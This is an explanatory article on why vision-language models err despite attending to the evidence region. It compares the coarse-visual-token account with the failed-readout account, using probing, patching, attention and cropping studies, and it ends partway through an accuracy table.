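# Why vision-language models look at the right place and still answer wrongly: coarse visual tokens or failed readout

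## How does a vision-language model turn a picture into an answer?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text and produces text. It joins a network that processes images to a large language model, which generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Applications include robotics, medical image analysis and autonomous driving. The models sometimes get simple things wrong. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, give the example of a model that calls a red traffic light green.

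Such an error can occur even when the model's attention, the mechanism by which one part of the network reads from another, falls on the right object. One explanation is that the vectors representing the traffic light are too coarse to determine its colour. The other is that the vectors do carry the colour, but the model's later layers fail to use it or override it with an expectation. Veikherman and colleagues recommend a better image encoder in the first case and better ways of locating and using the encoded evidence in the second.

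### From pixels to visual tokens

Suppose a model receives a street photograph with a small traffic light in it and the question "What colour is the traffic light?" Before any neural network runs, software resizes the picture. Models commonly handle large images by dynamic resizing, which scales the picture to a grid the model accepts, or by tiling, which cuts it into pieces (Zhao, Dang et al., *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, 2026). If the resizing shrinks the picture, several original pixels blend into one, and no later step can recover the lost detail.

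The model then divides the resized image into square patches. In the model described in the technical report *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), an image of 448 by 448 pixels becomes a grid of 32 by 32, or 1,024, patches, each 14 pixels on a side. A vision encoder turns the patches into feature vectors. Muse Glimmer's encoder has 50 layers and about 1.8 billion parameters. Its layers combine information from different patches, so the vector for the patch that holds the lamp also reflects the pole and the sky around it.

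Most developers start from an encoder already trained on images, often by a method called CLIP, which rewards an encoder for matching pictures with their captions. Captions seldom mention the colour of one small lamp, so this training does little to make the encoder preserve it. Later training may do more. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that the developers of Qwen2.5-VL later trained the encoder together with the rest of the model on questions about images. The Muse Glimmer team instead kept its encoder frozen throughout. A few recent designs have no encoder at all. Brown and Hoang (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, found that a model without an encoder did worse on visual understanding than one with an encoder, even after they enlarged its language model by the encoder's parameter count.

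A connector between the encoder and the language model maps the encoder's features into the space of word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the language model's input. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, whose connector was a single matrix. Multiplying a feature vector by this matrix gives a vector the same length as a word embedding. *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026) sorts connectors into two families. Projections like LLaVA's keep one output vector per patch, while resamplers compress a grid of any size into a fixed number of vectors, 64 in the model Flamingo and 32 in BLIP-2.

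Muse Glimmer does something in between, merging each 2-by-2 block of features into one vector. These vectors are the visual tokens. The example's 1,024 patches become 256 visual tokens, each covering a 28-by-28-pixel cell. A distant traffic light may fit inside one cell. The count varies between models. By the formulas in *VTCBench* (2025), an 896-by-896-pixel image yields 1,024 visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in its successor, Qwen3-VL.

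Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba that appears in many experiments on this subject, also adds information about the picture at several depths in the language model. It takes features from three levels of the encoder, projects each set through its own connector, and adds the results to the visual tokens in the first three layers of the language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). A colour that is missing from a visual token at the input may therefore still appear in that token a layer or two later.

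### From visual tokens to a word

The language model receives one sequence, with the visual tokens first and the tokens of the question after them. Every position in the sequence holds a vector, and each layer updates it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the update as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

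Here h(ℓ) stands for the vectors after layer ℓ, and h′(ℓ) for the same vectors halfway through the layer, after the attention step. Every layer adds to what is already there, so the vector at each position is a running sum of everything earlier layers wrote to it, called the residual stream. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network that works on each position separately, so only attention can carry information about the lamp's colour from a visual token to a later position in the sequence.

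A layer contains many attention heads. For a reading position t, a head compares a query vector computed at t with a key vector computed at each position s that t may read from, and turns the comparisons into weights a(t,s) that sum to 1. It then adds to the residual stream at t the vector

O · Σ a(t,s) · v(s)

where the sum runs over all the positions s, v(s) is a value vector computed from the state at s, and O is a learned matrix. The weights fix how much the head takes from each position, and the value vectors are what it takes.

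Suppose a head at the end of the question puts a weight of 0.6 on the traffic-light token. An attention map, which plots these weights over the image, will show a bright spot on the light. The head copies that token's value vector, scaled by 0.6. If red and green lamps produce nearly the same vector, the head has copied almost nothing about colour. If the vectors do differ, the later layers still have to convert that difference into a higher score for the word "red". A bright spot in the right place is therefore compatible with both explanations of the error.

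Language models of this type also use a causal mask, which lets each position read only from itself and earlier positions. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, write the mask as a number added to each comparison before the weights are computed, 0 for a permitted position and minus infinity for a later one, which makes the later position's weight exactly zero. When the image comes first, information can flow from the picture to the question but not back. Veikherman and colleagues conclude that the visual tokens of most current models encode only what the image supplies. The states at the traffic-light token are the same at every layer whether the user asks about the light or about the number of cars, and the question affects only what later positions take from them.

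This restriction comes from the order of the input. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, put the text before the image in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained classifiers to tell, from an object's visual tokens, whether the question concerned that object. Accuracy was near chance (50%) in the early layers and peaked in the middle and late layers. When the text only described objects, or there was no text, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer. Adding or subtracting the direction that marks an object as relevant flipped about 60% of correct answers to counting questions and nearly all correct answers on two other tasks.

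The model produces the answer word at the last token of the prompt, called the answer position. Information about the colour must reach that position first, either directly from the visual tokens or through the question's tokens. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the final step, called unembedding, which converts the last layer's state into a score for every entry in the vocabulary and the scores into probabilities. If "green" scores higher than "red", the model will normally answer "green".

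### The resolution account and the readout account

The resolution account holds that the visual tokens do not encode the evidence finely enough to determine the answer. The evidence region is the part of the picture that a person would need to see, in this case the lit lamp. Two photographs might differ only in that lamp, red in one and green in the other. If the resolution account is right about the error, their visual tokens are so similar that no computation on them could reliably tell the photographs apart, and a better language model would not help. Veikherman and colleagues call this a visual-representation failure, a somewhat broader term because an encoder might also discard a detail of a large object.

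According to the readout account, the visual tokens of the two photographs do differ in the relevant way, and the error arises later. This can happen in three ways.

Visual evidence may never reach the position where the model produces its answer. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, gave models pairs of photographs and asked which of four points in the second matched a marked point in the first, such as the same part of a different animal. In the three models tested, a readout from the visual tokens around those points was 14 to 26 percentage points more accurate than a probe at the answer position. The visual tokens therefore held information about the match that had not reached the answer position.

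The model may also fail to use visual evidence that reaches the answer position. When asked to match exact copies of abstract squiggles, Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly 41% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A probe of its activations at the answer position reached 64%.

The evidence may instead lose to a language prior, the answer the model favours from its training and the question's wording. Researchers measure this prior by asking the question without the image. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on images altered so that a familiar count no longer holds. In 62.5% of the cases where the model gave the familiar count, probes at the answer position assigned the true count more than half of the probability at some intermediate layer, before the familiar count took over. An error is of this kind if a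 weaker prior would have led to the right answer. If the evidence has no influence on the output, weakening the prior would not give it any.

Both accounts can be true, either of different errors or of the same error. A model may miss the colour of a distant lamp because one visual token blurs it into the background, and miscount the legs of a large animal in the foreground because of what it learned about animals. In a mixed case, the lamp's token may provide only weak evidence for red while the model's training biases it towards green. Either sharper visual tokens or a weaker prior would have corrected that answer. Veikherman and colleagues classify the evidence as either sufficient or insufficient, which makes counting easier but forces a mixed case like this into one category.

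### Probes, the logit lens and activation patching

The final answer alone cannot separate these possibilities, so researchers examine the states inside the model. Three methods carry most of the evidence.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a fact from a model's internal states. For the traffic light, researchers would collect the model's states for many pictures in which the light's colour is known, fit a classifier (often a single linear layer) and test it on new pictures. High accuracy shows that the states contain the fact in a form the classifier can decode. It does not show that the model uses the fact, because the method is correlational, a standard criticism that Belinkov reviewed in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). Low accuracy does not prove that the fact is absent, because a more expressive classifier might succeed. But as Barez and colleagues explain, more expressive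 classifiers can also work out an answer from incidental cues. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much of its accuracy remains.

The squiggle task shows that a probe can decode information the model barely uses. When Zhang deleted the component of the state that the probe read, or made it two or four times stronger, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar result in a text-only model. Removing features that only a truth probe relied on flipped at most 6% of outputs, while removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped up to 27%.

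The states a probe receives also matter. An input-matched probe gets only the states from which the model itself answers. A privileged readout also gets the location of the relevant object, which the model has to find on its own, so the readout can outperform the model for that reason alone.

The logit lens requires no training. It applies the model's unembedding to a state from an intermediate layer to produce a ranking of words. If "red" ranks far above "green" at the traffic-light token, the token probably encodes the colour. The lack of such a gap is only weak evidence that the colour is missing, because intermediate layers may store information in a format that the unembedding does not fit. A high rank also doesn't prove that the word influences the answer, because later layers may overwrite the word that ranks first at layer 10, as Lincroft and colleagues point out.

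In activation patching, researchers run the model on one input and save its internal states. They then run it on a very similar input, replace one state with its saved counterpart, and check whether the output changes. For example, suppose a lamp is red in one photograph and green in another. If inserting the lamp's visual token state from the red photograph into the run on the green one changes the answer to "red", that state was sufficient to change the answer in that setting.

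The direction of the swap determines what the experiment tests. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish two directions. Inserting a good state into a failing run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Inserting a bad state into a successful run tests whether the good state it replaces was necessary. The results can differ if a later component needs two inputs together, because spoiling either input breaks the answer but restoring only one doesn't fix it.

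Patching gives causal evidence, but only about the difference between the chosen inputs. If two photographs differ in the colour of a lamp, patching can show what carries the colour but not how the model found the lamp. Some networks also contain backup components that take over when researchers disturb the main one, which makes the main one look less important than it is. Most experiments also patch only one site at a time. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much this can miss in an idealised case with linear connections. When two sites interact through a mechanism described by a cubic formula, single-site patching cannot detect 30% of the dimensions along which the mechanism can vary. When five sites interact, the figure is 71.4%.

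## Do models look at the right place when they answer wrongly?

Two studies from 2025 found that a model's attention often falls on the image region containing the evidence even when its answer is wrong. The studies largely agree in their measurements but explain the errors in opposite ways.

### Measuring attention to the evidence region

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, examined four models (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.5) on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs. Each answer is a piece of text in the image, so a box around that text marks the evidence region. They averaged the attention weights from the answer position to the visual tokens over the heads in each layer. In LLaVA-1.5 these weights already form a map of the image. The other three models use resamplers as connectors, so for these they combined the weights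 with the connector's attention to the image patches.

Raw weights are misleading because some tokens attract heavy attention whatever the question is. One suggested reason is that the network uses them as registers, places to collect information about the whole image. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues ran each image a second time with the instruction "Write a general description of the image" and divided one map by the other:

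relative attention = attention under the question / attention under the general instruction

A patch with a weight of 0.02 in both runs scores 1. A patch whose weight rises from 0.005 to 0.02 when the model receives the question scores 4.

The attention ratio is the total relative attention inside the answer's box divided by the average total over all same-size boxes in the image. If attention were unrelated to the answer's location, the ratio would be about 1. The average ratio over the TextVQA validation set exceeded 1 in most layers of all four models and was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

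A ratio above 1 is a fairly weak requirement for any single image. By Markov's inequality, if the ratio is r, at most 1/r of the same-size boxes can receive at least as much relative attention as the answer's box. A ratio of 4 therefore puts the answer's box in the top quarter, but with a ratio of 1.2, up to 83% of the boxes could receive at least as much attention.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, measured how attention changes from layer to layer. They divided the average attention per token in one part of the input by the average over the whole input, so a value of 0.6 means that tokens in that part get 60% of the overall average. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, image tokens received less attention per token than text tokens in every layer, but the gap narrowed in the deeper layers. The first layer spread its attention almost evenly over the image, and layers 6 to 11 gave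 the image little attention. Layers 16 to 26 concentrated on a few small regions that matched the evidence.

They then used VisualCOT, a dataset in which people have marked the evidence region for each question. They compared attention to evidence tokens with attention to the other image tokens. Deeper layers attended more to the evidence tokens whether the model's answer was right or wrong. In the three best layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a randomly chosen evidence patch received more attention than a randomly chosen other patch about 89% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

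### Two conclusions from one observation

Zhang and colleagues considered whether models fail on small details because they cannot find them or because they find them but cannot perceive them well enough. Since attention was on the right box, they concluded that the limit was perception. BLIP-2's misreading of "moma" as "ama" fits this conclusion, because a person looking at the right sign from too far away might make the same kind of mistake. Accuracy also rose when they gave the models an enlarged crop of the box alongside the original image.

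Liu, Chen and colleagues asked instead whether a model fails to perceive the evidence or fails to use it. They treated attention to the evidence as a sign that the model had perceived it, and so concluded that failure to use the evidence was a major cause of errors. Their examples include a model that refused to answer although the evidence was visible, and one that connected "logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the words often occur together in its training text.

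Zhang and colleagues' two options leave out the possibility that a model finds and encodes the text but loses it in later layers, and Liu, Chen and colleagues' two options leave out the possibility that a model attends to the right tokens but those tokens are too coarse to read. Attention on the evidence region is evidence only against a failure to find that region.

Liu, Chen and colleagues also offered an experiment in support of their view, a method that highlights the evidence in the image. It uses about 100 annotated examples to pick the 10% of layers that locate evidence best. For a new question, it averages those layers' attention maps, removes isolated spikes and smooths the result. It then darkens the rest of the picture by multiplying each pixel by

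α + (1 − α) · e

where e is the attention score at that pixel and α is 0.5. A pixel with a score of 0 keeps half its brightness, and a pixel with a score of 1 keeps all of it. The model then answers from the altered picture.

Across eight models and four datasets of documents and photographs containing text, highlighting raised the share of exactly correct answers by 5.67 percentage points on average. The largest gain was 11.1 points, in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. The highlighting darkens part of the image and adds no detail, so these gains suggest that the original image often contained enough information for a correct answer.

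Three features of the experiment weaken its support for the readout account. First, the largest gain came from a model that used another model's attention. LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 ran out of memory when the researchers extracted their attention, so the researchers used Qwen2.5-VL-7B to locate the evidence for them. The Qwen and Gemma models, which used their own maps, gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points. Second, the researchers also changed the prompt for highlighted images, telling the model to use only words from the picture, especially those in the highlighted region. In a separate test, a prompt asking models to focus on the evidence made little difference to exact matches, but it was worded differently. Third, the researchers darkened the surroundings before the image reached the vision encoder. Because the encoder mixes information between patches, this may make the visual tokens for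 the evidence cleaner as well as easier to select.

### Where a head reads and what it finds there

An attention map shows a head's weights but not its value vectors. *Beyond Attention Maps* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two using pairs of medical scans of the same patient, one plain and one taken with a contrast agent. The anatomy lines up between the scans, but the contrast agent makes some tissue stand out, showing details that the plain scan does not. Models often answered wrongly from the plain scan and correctly from the enhanced one, though their attention maps stayed very similar.

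For liver scans where this happened, the researchers transferred either the attention weights or the value vectors from the enhanced run into the plain run, in all layers. Transferring the weights raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy by 22 percentage points, and transferring the values raised it by 38. For MedGemma, a medical model, the gains were 35 and 58 points. Values also had the larger effect when transferred from the plain run into the enhanced one, where Qwen3-VL lost 8 points with the weights and 25 with the values. Because the model had originally answered all the selected questions wrongly on the plain scan, almost any disturbance might have corrected some of them. The difference between the two transfers is therefore more informative than either gain alone. It shows that two runs can have similar attention maps but different answers mainly because the tokens in the same places carry different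 content.

A similar map can also accompany an error when the visual tokens' content is good. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) studied ten models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They placed one false sentence at the start of that reasoning, such as a statement that a black cap was red. The models then gave the false answer 46% of the time on questions about everyday scenes that they had answered correctly without the sentence. The causal mask kept the false sentence from changing the visual tokens, which had been good enough for a correct answer.

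The models still attended to the object in question when they adopted the false claim. In MiMo-VL-7B, attention per token was 3.9 times as high inside the object's box as in the rest of the image when the model adopted the claim, and 3.8 times as high when it resisted. In InternVL3.5-8B, the ratio was 1.5 when the model adopted the claim and 3.1 when it resisted, so stronger attention to the object was associated with recovery in that model. Amplifying attention to the image changed the two models' recovery rates by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points.

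*InCue* (2026) found both kinds of failure using one method, which shifts a model's attention towards a target region over several steps. When the target was extremely small, the correct answer's score barely changed even after attention had concentrated on the target. This happened mainly in runs with as few as 576 visual tokens. In other failures, the object was easy to see, but the model answered with the usual colour, such as red for a fire hydrant or white for a tablecloth.

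### Attention that the answer does not depend on

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) observed in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* that many heads put weight on the same uninformative tokens, such as those in the top-left corner of the image. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. Zhang and colleagues' division by a second map reduces the influence of these sinks, as does the spike filter in the highlighting method. However, division can give a patch a high relative score from a tiny absolute weight if the patch received almost no attention under the general instruction.

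A more basic question is whether the model needs the heads that appear to attend to the evidence. Researchers often search for "visual heads" by ranking all the heads in a model by their attention to a known target. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) tested such rankings on Qwen3-VL-8B, varying the type of question, the set of images and the positions from which attention was read. Rankings from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads. When attention was read from a different position, a median of only 49 heads stayed in the top 100.

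They then blocked each set of 100 heads from attending to the image and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. They subtracted the fall on an unrelated image to remove general damage, which gave each set a score. Blocking heads chosen for their attention from the last token of the prompt had no more effect than blocking random heads from the same layers. Blocking heads chosen for their attention from the words of a question like "Find the truck" had a larger effect. The set found on ordinary photographs scored 0.126, while random sets scored about zero. Blocking this set only at the question and answer options had the full effect, and blocking it only at the answer position had none. The 100 heads with the most attention to the image overall scored −0.002.

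This finding matters for the 2025 studies because both measured attention from the position that produces the answer. If newer models collect visual evidence mainly through the question's tokens, high attention to a region from the answer position may have little to do with the answer. The finding may not apply to the older models that Zhang and colleagues used. It also varies among recent models, and in Qwen3.5-9B a set of heads chosen from the last token did matter.

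Researchers also validate visual heads by steering them: they force the heads to attend to a chosen region and check whether the answer changes to match. None of the sets of heads that Kadir and Sonntag found steered the model better than random heads from the same layers. They used a very strong intervention, the default in earlier work, and a pilot suggested that weaker steering might distinguish some of the sets from random ones.

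### Wrong answers with misplaced attention

The average attention ratio can also hide cases where the model looked elsewhere. If half of a model's wrong answers had a ratio of 2.3 and the other half 0.7, the average would be 1.5, still above 1.

Several later studies found a difference in attention between right and wrong answers. Peng and colleagues also used TextVQA, and in all the models they compared, correct answers came with more attention to the relevant region. This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues, who found similar attention for right and wrong answers. Different measures might explain the conflict. Peng and colleagues did not divide by a second map, and they read attention from the last token of the question, which in a chat-style prompt normally comes before the answer position. They also tested different models.

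Ou, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs Really See It*, compared models on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, and found that models with more attention on the target object tended to be more accurate. They also weakened Qwen3-VL-8B's attention to the relevant region. Accuracy on 100 questions fell from 14% to 11% when they halved the attention weights and to 3% when they removed them. The largest drop was only 11 questions because accuracy started so low, but a drop is what one would expect if the model needs to read from that region.

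On the visual puzzles in *Mind's Eye* (2026), attention to the correct option correlated modestly with success (0.34). Even in the quarter of cases where the correct option got the most attention, accuracy was 35.7%, compared with more than 80% for people. When models chose a wrong option, they attended to it and the correct one about equally. *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary* (2026) compared correct and incorrect decisions about whether an object was present, using 300 examples for each of four models. Attention to the object did not consistently indicate, across models and types of decision, when to correct an answer.

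Together, these results support a weaker claim than the title *MLLMs Know Where to Look*. Models attend to the evidence on many of the questions they answer wrongly, but not all, and the proportion depends on the model, the task and how researchers measure attention.

### Right about the image, wrong about the question

Behaviour offers another way to find models that perceive something and then answer wrongly. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Ignorance of MLLMs*, wrote 893 pairs of multiple-choice questions. In each pair, one question asks plainly about the image, and the other adds a false premise, a hypothetical change or an irrelevant detail. If a model answers the plain question correctly, the researchers count it as having understood the image. The misleading rate is the share of those cases in which it then gets the other question wrong:

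misleading rate = (plain right, misleading wrong) / (all plain right)

Of the 15 models tested, VILA1.5-13B had the highest rate, at 62.30%, and Llama-3.2-90B-Vision had the lowest, at 18.47%. GPT-4o's rate was 19.53%. These figures probably include some cases where the model had not understood the image. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses gets, on average, a quarter of the plain questions right and then usually gets the misleading one wrong. The two questions may also require different details from the image.

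This study also found that, in two LLaVA-1.6 models, the tokens of the misleading questions attended less to the image than those of the plain questions. Some of these errors may therefore involve weaker attention to the image as well as poorer use of the visual information.

In *Seeing Is Not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models on questions with more than one possible referent, such as "What color is the car?" for a picture of several cars. The correct response was to list the possibilities or ask which one the user meant. By default, the models gave a single answer in 95.8% to 100% of cases. When the researchers told them to list the candidates first, in many responses the models named several candidates but still chose one.

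Marking the objects in the image did little on its own, and the models averaged only 18.3% correct responses. The average rose to 89.4% when the models also inspected the candidates, judged whether only one fitted, and then decided. They still answered at least 99% of the unambiguous questions correctly, so they had not simply learned to ask every time. Gemini-3.1-Pro was an exception, reaching 76% with marks alone and 89% when it listed the candidates first. For that model, better access to the objects was nearly enough.

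In these failures, the model states the evidence but does not act on it. That statement is stronger proof of perception than an attention map. But a model that picks one car may do so because it always gives a direct answer, and the colour it gives for that car may be correct. We therefore can't infer from this result how often a model that names a wrong colour has encoded the right one.

### Long reasoning can scatter attention

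Written reasoning might be expected to help a model use what it sees, but on perceptual questions it can do harm. Peng and colleagues gave seven models 1,450 TextVQA questions under three prompts, which asked for a direct answer, asked for step-by-step reasoning or guided the model to the relevant region. For each head they calculated

average attention per token in the relevant region / average attention per token in the whole image

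This ratio was lowest with step-by-step reasoning and highest with the region-guided prompt. Direct answers were also more accurate than reasoned ones. In many of the failures, the model described the scene correctly but reasoned about irrelevant parts of it.

To test whether focused heads matter, the researchers selected heads that directed a lot of attention to the image and concentrated it on a small area. Blocking these heads from the image cut Qwen3-VL-30B's accuracy on TextVQA from 90.44% to 42.27%, while blocking the same number of random heads left it at 88.80%. Focused attention is therefore necessary for many correct answers, though it does not guarantee them. The test blocked 10 of the 32 heads in every layer, a much larger share than Kadir and Sonntag blocked, which may partly explain the size of the effect.

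*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) found that stopping the reasoning early might correct about 32% of perceptual errors. The model could answer those questions correctly at an earlier point, so at least some of its errors arose during the reasoning rather than in the visual tokens.

Restoring attention to the relevant region helps only some models. When Peng and colleagues strengthened it during reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on HaloQuest, a test of visual hallucination, rose from 66.67% to 73.96%, but Qwen3-VL-30B's fell slightly, from 69.20% to 68.05%. Scattered attention also cannot explain most of the errors that Lyu and colleagues induced with a false sentence. In every model and type of task they examined, attention to the image when the model accepted the false claim was at least 74% of its level when the model rejected it.

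## Can an object be too small for its visual tokens to identify it?

Attention to the right part of an image does not help if the visual tokens there are nearly the same whatever the answer is. According to the resolution account, this happens with small objects.

### How many tokens a small object gets

LLaVA-1.5 resizes every image to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into patches 14 pixels on a side. This gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches and, because the connector keeps one vector per patch, 576 visual tokens. An object that covers 0.5% of the image gets

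0.005 × 576 ≈ 2.9 tokens

or about three. Its area is about 564 pixels, the same as a square 24 pixels wide. If the object is a printed word, its box might be 48 pixels wide and 12 tall, which leaves 6 pixels of width for each letter of an eight-letter word. The figures are lower still for InstructBLIP, which starts from 224 by 224 pixels. There the same object covers 1.3 patches, and the connector then compresses all 256 patches into a smaller, fixed number of tokens.

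Newer models accept much larger images, but people also send them much larger images. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, express an object's size as the number of tokens it spans per side:

S = m · s / t

Here m is the object's size in the original image (the square root of its bounding box's area, in pixels), s is the factor by which the image is scaled, and t is the width of one token in pixels. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a car 20 pixels wide in a drone photograph of 8000 by 6000 pixels. Recent Claude models shrink this photograph to less than a third of its width, leaving the car about 6 pixels wide. Each token is 28 pixels wide, so S is about 0.2, meaning the car spans about a fifth of a token's width.

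### Why later layers cannot recover lost detail

Let Y be the correct answer, X the original image, X′ the resized image and V everything the language model receives from the image. Software computes X′ from X alone, and the encoder and connector compute V from X′ alone. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, then gives

I(Y; V) ≤ I(Y; X′) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I(Y; V), the mutual information, measures how much V reduces uncertainty about Y. In words, each step can keep or discard information about the answer but cannot add any. A model may still guess correctly from its language prior, since the inequality limits only what it can learn from the image.

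The inequality concerns the information present, but a given network may be unable to extract all of it. Enlarging a blurred image adds no information, yet it can help a network that reads large letters better than small ones. Shi and colleagues explain this with usable information, the information that a particular kind of model can extract. Processing can increase usable information but not mutual information. A crop from the original image can increase both because it bypasses the first resizing.

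### Locating an object takes less detail than identifying it

Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels. A dark word on a white sign becomes a grey smear that still stands out from the white around it, but two different words may become nearly the same smear. Context also helps with location, since the position of a football shirt indicates roughly where its number is.

Picking one cell out of a 24-by-24 grid takes log₂ 576 ≈ 9.2 bits of information. Picking one five-character code takes more, 5 × log₂ 22 ≈ 22.3 bits, when each character can be any of 22 letters and digits.

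Vohra and Xu used such codes in an eye exam for seven models, including Claude, Gemini and GPT models. They printed each code in black on a small white label on a plain grey background and drew a thick red ring around it. The ring stayed visible however much the image shrank, so the models could always find the label. For each model, they estimated the readable size, the text height at which it read half the codes. No model read any code correctly when the text reached it at less than half that height. This is a clear case of the resolution account, and it explains how the attention ratio on TextVQA could be high even for wrong answers.

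*What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which visual tokens could be compressed several times more when the task was to find a region than when it was to recognise the region's content. But models can also fail to find an object. In *Four Tokens to Find Waldo* (2026), they had to find Waldo, a cartoon character who usually occupied at most 0.1% of a crowded picture. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Gemma-4-26B never succeeded, and three proprietary models that zoom automatically succeeded 26% to 38% of the time. Because the pictures are full of look-alikes, finding Waldo also requires recognising him.

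### Resizing, encoding and the connector

An object's visual tokens may be too coarse because resizing removed pixels, the encoder gave different images similar features, or the connector discarded part of the encoder's output.

In the eye exam, Claude Sonnet 5.5 could read capitals 4.2 pixels tall on a canvas 1024 pixels wide but needed 12.0 pixels on one 8000 pixels wide. Vohra and Xu tested whether shrinking the image explained the change by comparing two limits on image size. On large canvases, the newer limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the older one, so if shrinking explained the change, the smallest readable size should differ by the same factor. On the largest canvas, the measured factors were close to this prediction, at 1.78 for Sonnet and 1.73 for Claude Haiku 5.5. On the next largest, both were about 1.55. Shrinking is not the only influence, because Qwen3.8-27B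 received the three smaller canvases at full size and its smallest readable size still grew from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels across them.

An encoder can lose a difference that the resized pixels still contain, even when the object is large. The best-known evidence comes from *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), which introduced CLIP-blind pairs, pairs of images that CLIP embeds similarly but DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, embeds differently. The researchers looked for a visible difference in each pair and wrote questions about it to build the MMVP benchmark. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images. All the models they tested, including GPT-4V, struggled with these simple questions.

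This suggested that models inherit blind spots from CLIP, but the argument has gaps. CLIP summarises a whole image in one embedding, while LLaVA receives a vector for every patch, and two images can have similar summaries but different patch vectors. OpenAI also never disclosed GPT-4V's encoder, so its errors are hard to trace to CLIP. Later work weakened the conclusion for some tasks. A 2024 probing study, cited in *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025), found that the internal states of models with connectors retain enough information to classify images. Some newer models, such as the jointly trained Qwen2.5-VL, also no longer rely on a frozen CLIP encoder.

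Li and colleagues measured how the connectors of three models change the image vectors. LLaVA's connector turns 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers into 576 vectors of 4,096 numbers, so it has room to keep everything. Idefics2 reduces 576 vectors to 64, and Qwen2.5-VL reduces them to 144. Although the new vectors are longer, the total count of numbers falls by about 60% in Idefics2 and 30% in Qwen2.5-VL.

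Their first measure compares each image's nearest neighbours before and after the connector:

overlap = (neighbours on both lists) / k

where k is the length of each list. The overlap was around 50% for LLaVA and Idefics2 and only about 10% for Qwen2.5-VL. A low overlap need not mean a loss, however. The researchers also used the vectors to search for photographs of the same bird species. The share of searches with a correct match among the top five results fell from 21.8% to 17.2% after LLaVA's connector and from 30.8% to 25.3% after Idefics2's, but rose from 11.7% to 26.4% after Qwen2.5-VL's. Since a connector cannot add information about the image, Qwen2.5-VL's must have made existing information easier to use.

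For the second measure, they trained a network to reconstruct the encoder's features from the connector's output and recorded the reconstruction error at each patch. They applied it to VizWiz, a set of photographs taken by blind and low-vision people, with the answer's location marked. In LLaVA and Idefics2, accuracy tended to be lower when the patches containing the answer had larger reconstruction errors. Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relationship. In one photograph, LLaVA misread the fifth number in a row of numbers, and several patches covering that number had some of the highest reconstruction errors in the image.

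As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the errors may come from the reconstruction network rather than the connector. On VizWiz images, a small non-transformer network reconstructed LLaVA's features with an average error of 0.050, while a larger transformer had an error of 0.237 on the same features. Li and colleagues used transformers for Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL, so the higher errors they report for those models do not show that those connectors lose more information than LLaVA's. There is therefore suggestive evidence of harmful loss in the connector for the two older models, but none for Qwen2.5-VL.

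### Accuracy by object size, with and without a crop

To test the effect of size, Zhang and colleagues grouped TextVQA's validation questions by the share of the image that the answer's bounding box covers. The box was small (under 0.5% of the image) in 773 questions, medium (0.5% to 5%) in 2,411 and large (at least 5%) in 1,186. On LLaVA-1.5's grid, the 0.5% and 5% cutoffs equal about 3 and 29 patches.

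They then cropped the smallest square containing the box, resized it to the model's input resolution, and gave the model both the crop and the full image. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Small, full image | Small, with crop | Medium, full image | Medium, with crop | Large, full image | Large, with crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1 | 55.8 | 19.6 | 52.0 | 36.3 | 45.7 |
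| InstructBLIP | 21.8 | 69.6 | 30.6 | 61.6 | 45.3 | 53.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4 | 70.0 | 47.7 | 65.4 | 50.7 | 57.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4 | 70.4 | 65.1 | 75.5 | 68.6 | 71.1 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 75.6 | 72.8 | 81.3 | 69.2 | 71.7 |

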